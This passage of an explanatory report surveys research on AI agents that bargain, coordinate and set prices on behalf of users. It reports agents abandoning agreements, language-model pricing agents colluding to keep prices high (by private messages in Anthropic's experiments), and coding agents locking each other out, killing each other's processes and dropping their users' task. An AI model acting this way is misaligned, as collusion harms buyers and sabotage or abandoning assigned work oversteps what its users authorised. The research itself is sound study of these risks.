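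The losses are much larger when delay reduces profit. Each agent was told that its side's profit would shrink with every extra round. In the mildest setting, where each round cut both sides' profit by 10%, the agents kept 75% of the surplus, compared with 97.5% in equilibrium. Averaged over all the settings, some of which made delay far more expensive, they kept 66%, compared with 96%. Perfectly loyal agents that made no mistakes would have avoided almost all of this loss.

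Incompetence does not explain the whole difference, however. When GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini, the bargaining lasted 0.43 rounds longer than when GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2, and the seller's average profit was $931 instead of $680. Holding out earned the stronger agent's principal more, even though it made the bargaining longer. In equilibrium, neither side needs to hold out because both can work out in advance where it would lead, whereas real agents have to try it to find out.

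The harm from delay is also an assumption. AI agents exchange offers in seconds, so a few extra rounds would normally make almost no difference. They would matter if a manager had to approve each offer, or if the goods lost value during the bargaining.

### Agreements that agents don't keep

Negotiation over a supply contract ends with an agreement on paper. In many other situations, two agents agree on a plan and then each has to carry out its part.

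Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had two AI agents play a four-round game with a shared supply of materials such as wood and stone. Each agent has private projects that need particular combinations of materials. The agents can send each other up to five messages apiece, then both submit their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any material, neither agent gets anything. The researchers used three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash) and kept only scenarios that each model could solve alone when given all the information.

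Talking helped a lot, even though the agents' promises were not binding. When their goals conflicted most, pairs that could talk got 63% of the best possible total, compared with 18% for pairs that could not. Talking would not help like this in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, but here both agents wanted to avoid ordering too much.

The agents still ordered too much in 16% of rounds, and comparing scenarios gives a rough idea of why. In some scenarios, the two agents' goals were fully compatible, so both could have had everything they wanted. They still ordered too much in 7% of those rounds and lost 13% of the best possible total. Loyalty can't explain that loss, because neither agent had any reason to mislead the other. When the goals conflicted most, they ordered too much in 25% of rounds and lost 37% of the total. Conflict clearly made things worse, but some of the extra loss presumably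 also came from poor coordination, because supply was scarcer and left less room for error.

Loyal agents might also have a reason not to aim for the best total. When goals conflicted, reaching it usually meant that one user got much more than the other, so an agent that refused such a plan would be doing its job. Over four rounds, the agents could have taken turns getting the larger reward, which would have let both users do well on average. But the larger reward switched sides every round in only about 2% of the games where the projects stayed the same.

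In 42% of the rounds where the pair ordered too much, an agent had abandoned an agreement, according to a language model that the researchers used to label the conversations. Breaking an agreement would usually be a poor way to serve the user. If the agreed split uses up the whole supply of a material, an agent that takes more than its share leaves its own user with nothing, unless the other agent happens to take less than agreed. The payoffs therefore differ from those in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the broken agreements resemble defection.

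The agents' private notes suggest a mixture of causes. Sometimes an agent worked out its order from scratch, without referring to the split it had proposed. In other cases, an agent proposed a plan, the other agent accepted, and the first agent then switched to an order that would have earned its own user more. Yao and colleagues say they have not fully separated misunderstanding from deliberate defection.

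A further 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini tested whether secrecy was the cause. Both agents could see all of each other's projects from the start. The pair's share of the best total rose from 80% to 85%, so hidden information had been lowering their results. But the share of rounds with an abandoned agreement fell only from 15% to 14%. The agents also became more likely to settle on an early plan and repeat it when a better one was available.

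Models stronger than these three may keep better track of their agreements. GPT-5 mini already made far fewer mistakes than Qwen when each played with a copy of itself. But better memory would not stop models from defecting deliberately.

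## How the choice of agent and instructions becomes a dilemma of its own

Whether an agent sticks to an agreement depends partly on its user, who picked the model and told it how to behave. Users make these choices before the agents meet, and the best choice often depends on what the other user chooses. Choosing an agent and its instructions is therefore a game in its own right, and users can do badly in it even if their agents follow instructions perfectly.

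### Sending someone who cannot give way

A bargainer who could accept a worse deal has trouble convincing the other side that she won't. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, studied bargaining as a contest over such expectations, in which each side acts with the other's likely conclusions in mind. One way to win is to send an agent. Lecture slides from the University of Helsinki (2005) give the example of a seller whose agent earns a bonus only if a car sells for 10,000. A buyer might doubt the seller's own claim that he would refuse less, but can believe the same claim from the agent, who gains nothing by accepting a lower price.

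Instructions to an AI agent can have the same effect. Suppose again that a bike's owner would accept $50, the buyer would pay $80, and two flexible agents would settle on $65. If the owner gives her agent a minimum of $70 that it cannot change, and the buyer's agent knows this, the bike sells for $70. The buyer can likewise lower the price to $60 by setting a fixed maximum. If both set these limits, no price satisfies both agents and the bike doesn't sell.

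| | Buyer's agent flexible | Buyer's agent fixed at $60 or less |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner's agent flexible** | $15, $15 | $10, $20 |
| **Owner's agent fixed at $70 or more** | $20, $10 | $0, $0 |

Each cell lists the owner's gain first. Being tough is better than being flexible only if the other side is flexible. Game theorists call this game Chicken. It has two equilibria in which one user is tough and the other is flexible, but the game doesn't determine which one is tough. In another equilibrium, each user is tough a third of the time. One sale in nine then fails, and each user gains $13.33 on average instead of the $15 that two flexible agents would get.

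### Paying managers to be aggressive

In the 1980s, economists found a situation in which toughness is best whatever the other side does. John Vickers published an early version in 1985, and *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) analyzed it in detail. In this situation, two firms sell the same product, and its price falls as they sell more. Each firm has an owner, who wants only profit, and a manager, who decides how much to sell. The owner can reward the manager for profit alone or partly for sales. Rewarding sales makes the manager sell more than would otherwise be most profitable.

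Let the price be *a* − *q*₁ − *q*₂, where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the amounts the two firms sell, and let each unit cost *c* to make. To keep the algebra short, choose units so that *a* − *c* = 1. A firm then earns 1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ on each unit. A manager with a sales bonus acts as if each unit earned an extra amount *s*, so the first manager maximizes

(1 + *s*₁ − *q*₁ − *q*₂) × *q*₁

and does best by selling *q*₁ = (1 + *s*₁ − *q*₂)/2. The second manager reasons in the same way. Solving the two equations together gives

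*q*₁ = (1 + 2*s*₁ − *s*₂)/3 and *q*₂ = (1 + 2*s*₂ − *s*₁)/3

A bonus for the first manager raises the first firm's sales and lowers the second firm's, because the second manager expects a more crowded market and cuts back. The first firm's actual profit is

(1 − *s*₁ − *s*₂) × (1 + 2*s*₁ − *s*₂)/9

There are three cases to work out:

- If neither owner pays a sales bonus, each firm sells 1/3 and earns 1/9.
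- If only the first owner pays one, her profit is (1 − *s*₁)(1 + 2*s*₁)/9, which is highest at *s*₁ = 1/4. Her firm sells 1/2 and earns 1/8, while the other sells 1/4 and earns 1/16.
- If both pay one, each owner's best bonus is a quarter of 1 minus the other's, so both settle on 1/5. Each firm sells 2/5 and earns 2/25.

| | Second owner rewards profit only | Second owner also rewards sales |
|---|---|---|
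| **First owner rewards profit only** | 1/9, 1/9 | 1/16, 1/8 |
| **First owner also rewards sales** | 1/8, 1/16 | 2/25, 2/25 |

These profits are in units of (*a* − *c*)². Since 1/8 is more than 1/9 and 2/25 is more than 1/16, each owner earns more by rewarding sales, whatever the other does. But when both do so, each earns 2/25 instead of 1/9, so the owners face a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the product costs $10 to make and its price starts at $40 and falls by $1 for every thousand units sold, each firm earns $72,000 instead of $100,000. Buyers gain because the price drops from $20 to $16.

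This complicates the idea of a loyal agent. An owner would earn more with a manager who cared too much about sales than with one who shared her goal exactly, provided the rival knew the manager's goal.

### What the managers' dilemma depends on

The rival has to know about the bonus because the whole benefit comes from the rival's reaction. Fershtman and Judd assume that each manager knows how the other earns a bonus. If the second manager could not tell that the first had a sales bonus, he would not cut back, and the first owner would gain nothing from paying it. An AI agent's instructions are normally private, so telling it to be aggressive would not scare off a rival that has never dealt with it. The user could announce the instructions, but the other side would have to believe her. A firm whose agents deal with the same partners every week would find it easier to build a reputation for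 toughness.

The result also depends on how the rival responds to aggression. Fershtman and Judd show that it reverses when firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price. If one firm raises its price, the other can safely raise its own, so each owner wants a manager less aggressive than herself. Both firms then earn more, at the buyers' expense. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, reached the same conclusion. Delegation can therefore help two principals escape a dilemma as well as create one. When firms compete on quantity, the effect also fades as the number of firms grows, because one manager's bonus no longer changes much for the others.

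An agent that is much more aggressive than its user wants can also remove the dilemma. In *Managerial delegation theory revisited*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini let managers bargain with their owners for a bigger sales bonus. Once managers have more than a third of the bargaining power, an owner who alone pays for sales earns less than 1/9. In the equations above, this happens when the bonus passes 1/2, twice the size that is best for her. Rewarding profit alone then becomes a second equilibrium, which both owners prefer to the old one. AI agents do not bargain over pay, but a model that was much more aggressive than its user asked could have a similar effect, because users would have less reason to ask for aggression at all.

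### Models with different habits

A user who chooses an AI model as their agent may also be choosing a strategy. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten small and medium-sized open-weight models play five games against one another, with 300 single-round repetitions of each match. The games included Chicken and a market like Fershtman and Judd's.

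In the market game, the Llama and Qwen models mostly sold aggressively, while most of the Granite and Mistral models limited their sales. Llama 3.3 70B earned the most, 49 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Granite 4.1 8B earned the least, 8. The aggressive models probably profited from opponents that were limiting their sales anyway. They were not deterring their rivals from selling more, because the models did not know whom they faced.

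In Chicken, Granite 4.1 8B took the tough option in 96% of rounds and scored 70, one of the lowest results. The smaller Granite 4.1 3B, from the same family, never took it and scored 88, one of the highest. The same model can also be timid in one game and reckless in another. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones, so a user could not rely on choosing the largest.

Mammadli and colleagues also tried software that learns from each round's result which model to send next. The best version used a simple method that tracked how much each model had earned. It still did worse than always sending the best single model, although a user would have to know in advance which model that was.

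Stronger models also differ in how much they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 frontier models from seven developers on 38 games and found differences in cooperation between developers and between generations of models.

Instructions can change these habits, but not always. According to *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), Phelps and Russell (2025) told models to be cooperative, altruistic, competitive or selfish, and the models' behaviour in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma changed accordingly. But in an earlier shopping experiment by Phelps and Ranson (2023), a model's prior training could override what its user wanted. Telling agents to haggle aggressively also made little difference in Project Deal.

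### A dilemma between two users choosing agents

Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat the choice of an AI agent as a game like the one between the two owners. In their main example, two parties negotiate a contract through agents. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. The second party can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Strong models produce a more valuable contract. The tool adds a little value too, but it mainly gets the second party a larger share.

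| | First party: strong model | First party: cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| **Second party: strong model, no tool** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Second party: cheap model, no tool** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Second party: strong model with tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Second party: cheap model with tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Each cell lists the first party's payoff first, and payoffs are net of what each party spends on its agent. The cheap model is better for the first party in every row, and the cheap model with the tool is best for the second party in both columns. Those choices are therefore the only equilibrium, and each party gets 3.90. If both had used strong models without the tool, they would have got 3.91 and 4.23, which is a Pareto improvement, though the first party would gain only 0.01.

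The tool causes much of the parties' combined loss. It costs the second party 0.91 and makes the contract only 0.24 more valuable. The second party still benefits from using it because it moves about 8% of the contract's value from the first party to the second. When both use cheap models, adding the tool leaves the second party 0.05 better off and the first party 0.72 worse off.

Madmon and Tennenholtz chose the numbers to illustrate the problem, so the example is not evidence that the problem is common, but the kind of waste it describes is plausible. Many products for negotiating agents, such as market data or profiles of the other side, could help the user who buys them mostly by getting that user a bigger share of the same deal. Each user may then have good reason to pay for these products, even though the two users together pay more than the products add to the deal's total value.

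### Changing the choice of agents

To remedy this, the platform where the agents meet could ban the tool. Both parties would then choose the cheap model, and the total would rise from 7.80 to 8.47. But the second party would get 3.85 instead of 3.90, so the ban is not a Pareto improvement, and the second party would have reason to oppose it. The ban would become a Pareto improvement if the first party paid the second between 0.05 and 0.72 for giving up the tool.

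A promised payment can also work without anyone having to pay it. Suppose two users must choose whether their agents will communicate in ordinary language or a structured format. The first user has a powerful model and prefers ordinary language, while the second has a cheaper model and prefers the structured format. If both choose ordinary language, the first user gets 5 and the second gets 3. These payoffs are reversed if both choose the structured format. If they choose differently, their agents misunderstand each other and each user loses 2.

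Either format would be fine if both users chose it, but each may hold out for their own favourite. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that the platform promise to pay 8 to any user who chooses language when the other chooses structure. Language then gives the first user 5 or 6, compared with −2 or 3 for structure, and gives the second user 3 or 6, compared with −2 or 5. Both users now do better with language whatever the other does, so both choose it and the platform never has to pay. But the users must believe that it would pay, and the second user still gets less than the first. It would be fairer for the platform to toss a coin and recommend the same format to both. Neither user gains by ignoring the recommendation if the other follows it, and each gets 4 on average.

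Madmon and Tennenholtz tested remedies on behaviour from real models using GLEE, a large collection of bargaining games between language models. Two users, Alice and Bob, each choose one of 13 models, and each user's payoff is the average amount their model earned against the other's across dozens of market set-ups. With no intervention, the only equilibrium is for Alice to choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob to choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a combined payoff of about 0.073.

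If the platform allows only Google's Gemini models other than Gemini 1.5 Flash, the users' combined payoff rises by 11%. If Gemini 1.5 Flash is also allowed, there is a second equilibrium in which both users choose it and their combined payoff is lower than with no restriction. A platform therefore needs good data on how the models play against each other before it can restrict them safely. It might also restrict users to its own models for commercial reasons, whether or not this helps the users.

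The other remedy leaves all 13 models available. The platform recommends a model to each user, drawing the pair at random from a short list, and gives out vouchers if both users follow its recommendations. The combined payoff rises by 30%, to about 0.095. The vouchers cost about 10% of the original payoff, so about two-thirds of the gain remains after paying for them. Nearly all of the voucher money goes to Alice.

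Both percentages measure the total, which can rise while one user loses, as happened when the platform banned the tool. The models in the data are also well out of date. The example is more useful for showing that a platform could calculate such a scheme from records of past negotiations, which large platforms will have. The platform would need a reason to spend money on the scheme, such as a fee that rises with the value of each deal.

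### When users copy whoever earns more

Madmon and Tennenholtz assume that each user works out the best response to the other. Many users would be more likely to ask what works for other people and copy it. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this copying in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. In their example, many AI assistants share an online service that slows down when it gets too many requests. Each user does better if her own assistant sends requests without restraint, but everyone is worse off if all the assistants do.

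Willis and colleagues asked three models to write strategies for games of this kind. They requested a selfish strategy in half of the instructions and a collective one in the other half, using several synonyms for each, such as "opportunistic" and "prosocial". Each model described its strategies in words and then turned them into code. This produced 9,216 strategies, which could play in large groups without further calls to the models. In each round, an agent received only a count of how many others had cooperated in the previous round. Agents could not communicate or recognize one another, and each game lasted 20 rounds.

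There were three games:

- **Public goods:** each agent keeps 1 unit or contributes it. The contributions double in value, and everyone shares them equally.
- **Collective risk:** each agent keeps 1 unit or contributes it. Everyone receives 2 units if at least half of the group contributes, and nobody does otherwise.
- **Common pool:** agents harvest a shared resource, such as a forest, either gently or intensively. It grows back after gentle harvesting, but if everyone harvests intensively in the first round, nothing is left.

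The table shows how often the strategies cooperated when Willis and colleagues tested them in groups of four against every possible sequence of play by the others. The figure for collective instructions comes first.

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68%, 8% | 79%, 19% | 51%, 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39%, 14% | 70%, 22% | 33%, 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67%, 9% | 91%, 24% | 67%, 15% |

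All three models followed the instructions but interpreted them differently. To see how this affected welfare, Willis and colleagues formed groups of 4 to 256 strategies from one model and varied the share that were collective.

In the public goods game, Gemini's groups did well even when every strategy was selfish, because its selfish strategies were more likely to start by cooperating. Welfare in Claude's and GPT's groups collapsed when the share of collective strategies fell to around 40%, and GPT's mostly selfish groups came close to the worst possible result.

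In the collective risk game, only half the group needs to contribute. Claude's groups did well when about 40% of their strategies were collective, while GPT's needed 45% and Gemini's 50%. Above those shares, too many agents contributed and some of the contributions were wasted.

In the common pool game, Gemini did best of the models in small groups and worst in large ones. Its groups of four did well with any mix of strategies, but a group of 64 achieved only half of the possible welfare even when every strategy was collective. Claude's and GPT's groups did well at every size if all their strategies were collective.

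A developer who tested a model only in small groups, or in only one game, could therefore misjudge how its agents would behave in a crowd.

For the copying simulation, Willis and colleagues gave each of 512 users a model and a type of instruction, and put the users into random groups of either 4 or 64. After four games, each user looked at one other user at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and instructions if that user had earned more. A few users also switched at random. The simulation repeated this 2,000 times. In the results below, welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

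| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the larger groups, selfish instructions took over in all three games, and nearly all of the possible gains from cooperation disappeared. The score of 23% in the collective risk game fits this pattern, because a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributed would score about 24%. GPT with selfish instructions became the most popular choice in the public goods game (65% of users) and the collective risk game (80%).

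Larger groups do worse partly because each user loses more by cooperating. In the public goods game, an agent that contributes 1 unit gets half of it back in a group of four, but only a thirty-second of it in a group of 64. Chance also helps small groups, because four collective users occasionally land in the same group, earn more than most other people, and attract imitators, while 64 almost never land together.

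Selfish instructions do not always lead to a bad result, however, because an agent pursuing its own user's interests can still cooperate when cooperation benefits that user. When Willis and colleagues made users respond more strongly to differences in earnings, 87% of those in groups of four ended up with a selfish Gemini agent in the common pool game. Welfare still reached 94%, because those agents harvested carefully enough to sustain the resource.

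Willis and colleagues present the simulation as a warning about where copying could lead, not a forecast. It leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs, and its agents cannot make agreements. It also assumes that users know how much other people earn. The employees who had the weaker model in Project Deal did not seem to notice their worse prices, so they would have had little reason to copy anyone. But even when the simulated users paid less attention to earnings, and so copied less readily, welfare in groups of 64 was still only 19% to 26%.

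### What people tell their agents to do

The simulation does not show which instructions real people would give. Research from before language-model agents suggests that those instructions might be fairly generous. In 2019, Celso de Melo and colleagues found that people who programmed a self-driving car in advance for a social dilemma cooperated more than people who made the decisions themselves as they arose. They attributed the difference to people thinking less about their immediate gain when they program ahead. People also behave more fairly in bargaining games when they act through a programmed agent, according to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field.

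*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found something similar in a game where a group had to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when artificial agents played for them, though participants wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than people would. But the gains were unequal, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* reports that most participants would have preferred to play for themselves.

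These results may not carry over to current agents. Someone who programs a car has to decide what it will do in each situation, which may prompt them to think about fairness. But someone who uses a language model can ask for the best price and let the agent decide how to get it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* cites evidence that people become less honest when they delegate to AI, possibly because they feel less responsible for what the agent does.

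Experiments have found a lot of variety when people write instructions for language models. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* describes a marketplace experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated for them. The results varied more than when people negotiated with each other. In the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, participants' instructions also ranged from ruthless to warm. But the participants were trying to win, so their prompts are a poor guide to what people would write for an everyday purchase.

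Users have a selfish reason to instruct their agents to be fair when the other side is a person. People generally cooperate less with machines than with other people. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* found that this gap closes when a language-model agent behaves fairly, but not when it behaves selfishly or altruistically. The best instructions for the user may therefore be neither of the two types that Willis and colleagues compared.

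Even if most people started with generous instructions, they might not keep them. In the simulation with groups of 64, a few users who switched to selfish instructions at random would earn more than the rest, and others would copy them. A generous start would probably delay this but not stop it. Most consumers negotiate too rarely to learn which instructions earn more, but a firm with thousands of supplier contracts can test different ones and keep whichever pays best. Any drift towards selfish agents would therefore probably start with firms.

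## When cooperation between agents harms people outside the deal

When two firms fail to cooperate, other people may benefit. In the 1987 model by Fershtman and Judd, two owners who both rewarded their managers for sales lost money, but their buyers paid $16 instead of $20. Those buyers were outsiders, people affected by a deal or market who have no agent in it. If the owners had escaped their dilemma, the buyers would have paid the higher price.

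### Two sellers and a hundred buyers

Suppose two sellers offer the same phone charger, which costs each of them $10. A hundred buyers would each pay up to $20 for one. They all buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices match. Each seller can charge $18 or $15.

| | Second seller charges $18 | Second seller charges $15 |
|---|---|---|
| **First seller charges $18** | $400, $400; buyers $200 | $0, $500; buyers $500 |
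| **First seller charges $15** | $500, $0; buyers $500 | $250, $250; buyers $500 |

Each cell lists the first seller's profit, the second seller's profit and the buyers' total gain. Charging $15 is better for each seller whatever the other does, so both charge it and earn $250 each, though they could have earned $400 each if both had charged more. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma for the sellers, but the outcome that hurts them gives buyers a low price. If the sellers could choose any price, they would keep undercutting each other until the price was close to $10, which economists call Bertrand competition.

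Raising the price from $15 to $18 is a Pareto improvement if we count only the sellers, but it transfers $300 to them from the buyers. It can also destroy value. Suppose 20 of the buyers would pay no more than $16 and stop buying at $18. The sellers then gain $140 and the buyers lose $260. The $120 difference is surplus lost from sales that no longer happen.

This kind of cooperation is collusion. Buyers can collude against sellers too, for example by agreeing not to bid against each other at an auction.

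In a single round, neither seller has a reason to stay at $18. But most sellers set prices repeatedly. A seller that cuts its price to $15 earns an extra $100 in that round, but if the other seller follows, the seller that cut first earns $150 less in every later round. An agent that thinks ahead may therefore keep the price high out of loyalty to its own firm, without any agreement with the other seller.

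### Pricing agents that avoid a price war

Economists first studied this problem in simpler software. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues simulated a market in which programs set prices and learned by trial and error. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. Researchers later found that this result depends on how the programs explore different prices, how their designers tune them and whether the sellers use the same kind of program. In 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that language models also set high prices when they could see a detailed market history, including their rivals' prices.

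*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such results depend on what the agents can see. In its simplest market, two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one makes every sale. Each unit costs 0.10 to make, and buyers will pay up to 0.36. The price doesn't affect how much people buy, only how buyers and sellers divide a fixed gain. Given the prices available to most of the agents, competition should bring the price down to between 0.10 and 0.126.

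Most of the agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a fast Google model. Their instructions told them not to communicate with competitors and to set prices independently. The main comparison was between two set-ups:

- **Full record:** the agent sets a price every round. It sees what happened in each of the last 100 rounds, including the other seller's prices, and its top priority is long-run profit.
- **Summary:** the agent sees only a summary of how each of its own prices has performed. Every 25 or 50 rounds, it chooses how likely it is to charge each price, and a program draws its prices from those odds.

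In both set-ups, the agent keeps written notes from one decision to the next. The table shows what happened when both sellers used the same set-up, along with the average for ordinary learning programs. It leaves out one such program, UCB, which often kept prices high.

| Sellers' agents | Average price | Buyers' share of the gain | Sellers' share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models with the full record | 0.322 | 15% | 85% |
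| Language models with a summary | 0.113 | 95% | 5% |
| Ordinary learning programs | 0.124 | 91% | 9% |

The same model can therefore leave buyers with nearly all of the gain or very little of it. To find out why, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in another market, where the two products differ and a higher price drives some buyers away. The information available to the agent mattered much more than how it stated its price, which made almost no difference.

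| What each agent could see | Average price | Buyers' gain | Sellers' profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record with rival's prices | 1.91 | 33.7 | 67.4 | 101.1 |
| Full record without rival's prices | 1.73 | 49.6 | 59.4 | 109.0 |
| Summary with rival's prices | 1.71 | 50.7 | 59.4 | 110.2 |
| Summary without rival's prices | 1.61 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 113.2 |
| *Competitive benchmark* | 1.47 | 71.5 | 44.6 | 116.1 |
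| *Monopoly benchmark* | 1.93 | 32.7 | 67.5 | 100.2 |

With the full record, the agents charged almost as much as a monopolist would. Hiding the rival's prices or summarizing the record removed roughly half the increase over the competitive price, and doing both removed more. Each row averages only five runs, some of which differed widely, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

The agents' notes suggest an explanation. In 94% of their notes, agents with the full record mentioned ideas such as avoiding a price war or holding a high price for the rival to follow. They sometimes turned down a profitable price cut because they expected the rival to respond with lower prices. Agents with a summary mostly wrote about which of their own prices had sold well. Notes are not a reliable guide to how a model reaches its decisions, but these fit the prices the agents charged.

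Hiding information from the agents does not reliably protect buyers, however. When an agent with the full record faced one with a summary, and both could see the other's price, the market price averaged 0.356 and buyers kept 2% of the gain. When the agent with the summary could not see its rival's price, it still learned from its own sales that high prices were safe. The market price fell only to 0.260, and buyers kept 39%. Adding sellers did not reliably help either. A market of four agents with the full record settled at the maximum price, while some mixed markets of three became fully competitive. Each of these mixed and larger markets was run only once, so the results don't show how often each outcome occurs.

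A competitor that keeps undercutting a high price can bring it down. One ordinary learning program that used its rival's prices kept its own price slightly below that of an agent with the full record, and earned 71% of the profit. After about 200 rounds the agent abandoned the high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19.

Sellers may also adopt language models for reasons unrelated to high prices. Against four ordinary learning programs, the agent with a summary earned 71% to 72% of the sellers' combined profit, mostly by undercutting them. Buyers kept 72% to 84% of the gain in those markets. But once several sellers have switched, the price depends on how they set up their agents.

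These markets have no stock limits, search costs or new competitors, so their prices are not forecasts for real shops. Hiding prices from rivals would also be hard in a real online market, because buyers need to see them.

### Anthropic's experiments with three to eight sellers

The agents that Bichler and colleagues tested could not send messages. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar pricing game among three to eight agents, which all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximize its own profit. When these agents could message one another privately, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by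 using a public board of listings.

Anthropic does not report how high the prices went or how many times it ran the game, so the experiment provides little information about the harm to buyers. It does show that banning private messages would not be enough to make such agents compete.

Anthropic's explanation is that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices. This tendency can also prevent useful cooperation. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards. In another experiment, agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million job requests. So agents that collude on prices won't necessarily cooperate where cooperation helps everyone.

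Cooperation between agents can also hurt one of their own users. Anthropic told three copies of a model to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, but didn't tell them about one another. The agents took each other for saboteurs, locked each other out of their accounts and killed each other's processes. With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In several of those runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. That was probably better than continued sabotage, but a user who needed a particular language would have wanted a say.

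### Whether buyers' agents restore the balance

Buyers can use agents too. An agent that compares every offer and cancels every unwanted extra should make things harder for sellers, but sellers can respond, and some buyers will not have an agent.

*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a car rental market in which language models played 200 renters, their assistants and six rental firms. The firms charged a daily rate of about $70, less than their cost of $80, and made up the difference with two fees. One was a refuelling fee of up to $15, which applied unless the renter personally filled the tank. The other was a fee of up to $12 for an extra that the renter could cancel online before a deadline. Renters without an assistant cancelled the extra in time on 36% of rentals. When an assistant was allowed to cancel for them, the figure was 97%.

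An older economic argument implies that such assistants will hurt everyone else. Customers who pay hidden fees subsidize the low advertised price. If half of them stop paying, sellers have to raise that price for everyone, and people without an assistant pay both the higher price and the fees. Before running the simulation, Huang and Xiao used a simpler model, which didn't involve language models, to predict that the assistants would cost unassisted renters $3.60 a day.

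Half of the renters in each of 30 simulated markets then got an assistant. When the firms could not change their terms, assisted renters spent $13.70 a day less than they would have without one. When the firms could adapt, the saving fell to $8.70. Of that, $5.00 came from lower bills and $3.70 came from getting a car. Renters without an assistant sometimes failed to finish a booking and had to spend $120 on taxis.

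The firms raised their daily rate by $4.40 and recovered about 55% of their lost fee revenue. But they also cut the fees, which helped the unassisted renters. Those renters spent about $0.40 more a day on average, with a plausible range from $0.60 less to $1.30 more, so the simulation showed no clear harm to them.

Real customers may do worse than the simulated renters, who looked at the fine print on 83% of days. A study of real online shoppers found that between 0.1% and 1% opened a licence agreement. When Huang and Xiao replaced the renters with simple programs that never read the terms, people without an assistant paid $5.60 a day more, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Sellers' behaviour also mattered. When a different language model played every role, its firms charged low fees from the start, and unassisted renters saved $4.70 a day. Firms can also obstruct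 the assistants. When renters could cancel only by phone, those with assistants succeeded 13% of the time.

This experiment does not show what buyers' agents could do against collusion, because the rental firms were competing with one another. The results from Bichler and colleagues are less encouraging. In their simplest market, every buyer already bought from the cheapest seller, which is the most a price-comparing agent could do, yet agents with the full record still took 85% of the gain. Buyers' agents might do better by haggling or finding new sellers, but neither study tested this.

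Shopping assistants could even weaken competition. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, analyse a market with products of high, middle and low quality, in which an assistant shows each shopper the two that suit them best. Some shoppers compare the middle product with the better one, and others compare it with the cheaper one. The middle product's seller charges everyone the same price, so if it cuts the price to attract bargain hunters, it also earns less from everyone else. It may instead give up the bargain hunters and keep its price high, which puts less pressure on the other sellers to lower theirs.

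An agent that chooses products for its user can also raise prices. People sometimes pay too much attention to price and too little to quality, which forces sellers of good products to charge less. A loyal agent would give quality its proper weight, so those sellers could charge more. Guo and colleagues find that whether prices rise or fall depends on which products a shopping site already sells. Adding an assistant can raise both prices if the site sells the high- and middle-quality products, but both prices fall if it sells the high- and low-quality ones. These results are theoretical, and nobody has yet measured the size of the effects in a real market.

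### What competition law covers

Liability for price-fixing under US federal law depends on whether there was an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the most important recent ruling on pricing software, the Third Circuit explained that similar prices alone do not prove an agreement, because competitors can arrive at them independently. A plaintiff must point to something more, such as a motive to conspire or conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone.

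Guests sued casino hotels in Atlantic City that used the same pricing software. They allege that the hotels gave the software private data about their rooms, that it used all the hotels' data to recommend prices, and that the hotels accepted 90% of its recommendations. A lower court dismissed the case, but the Third Circuit revived it in July 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), the Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing survive a motion to dismiss.

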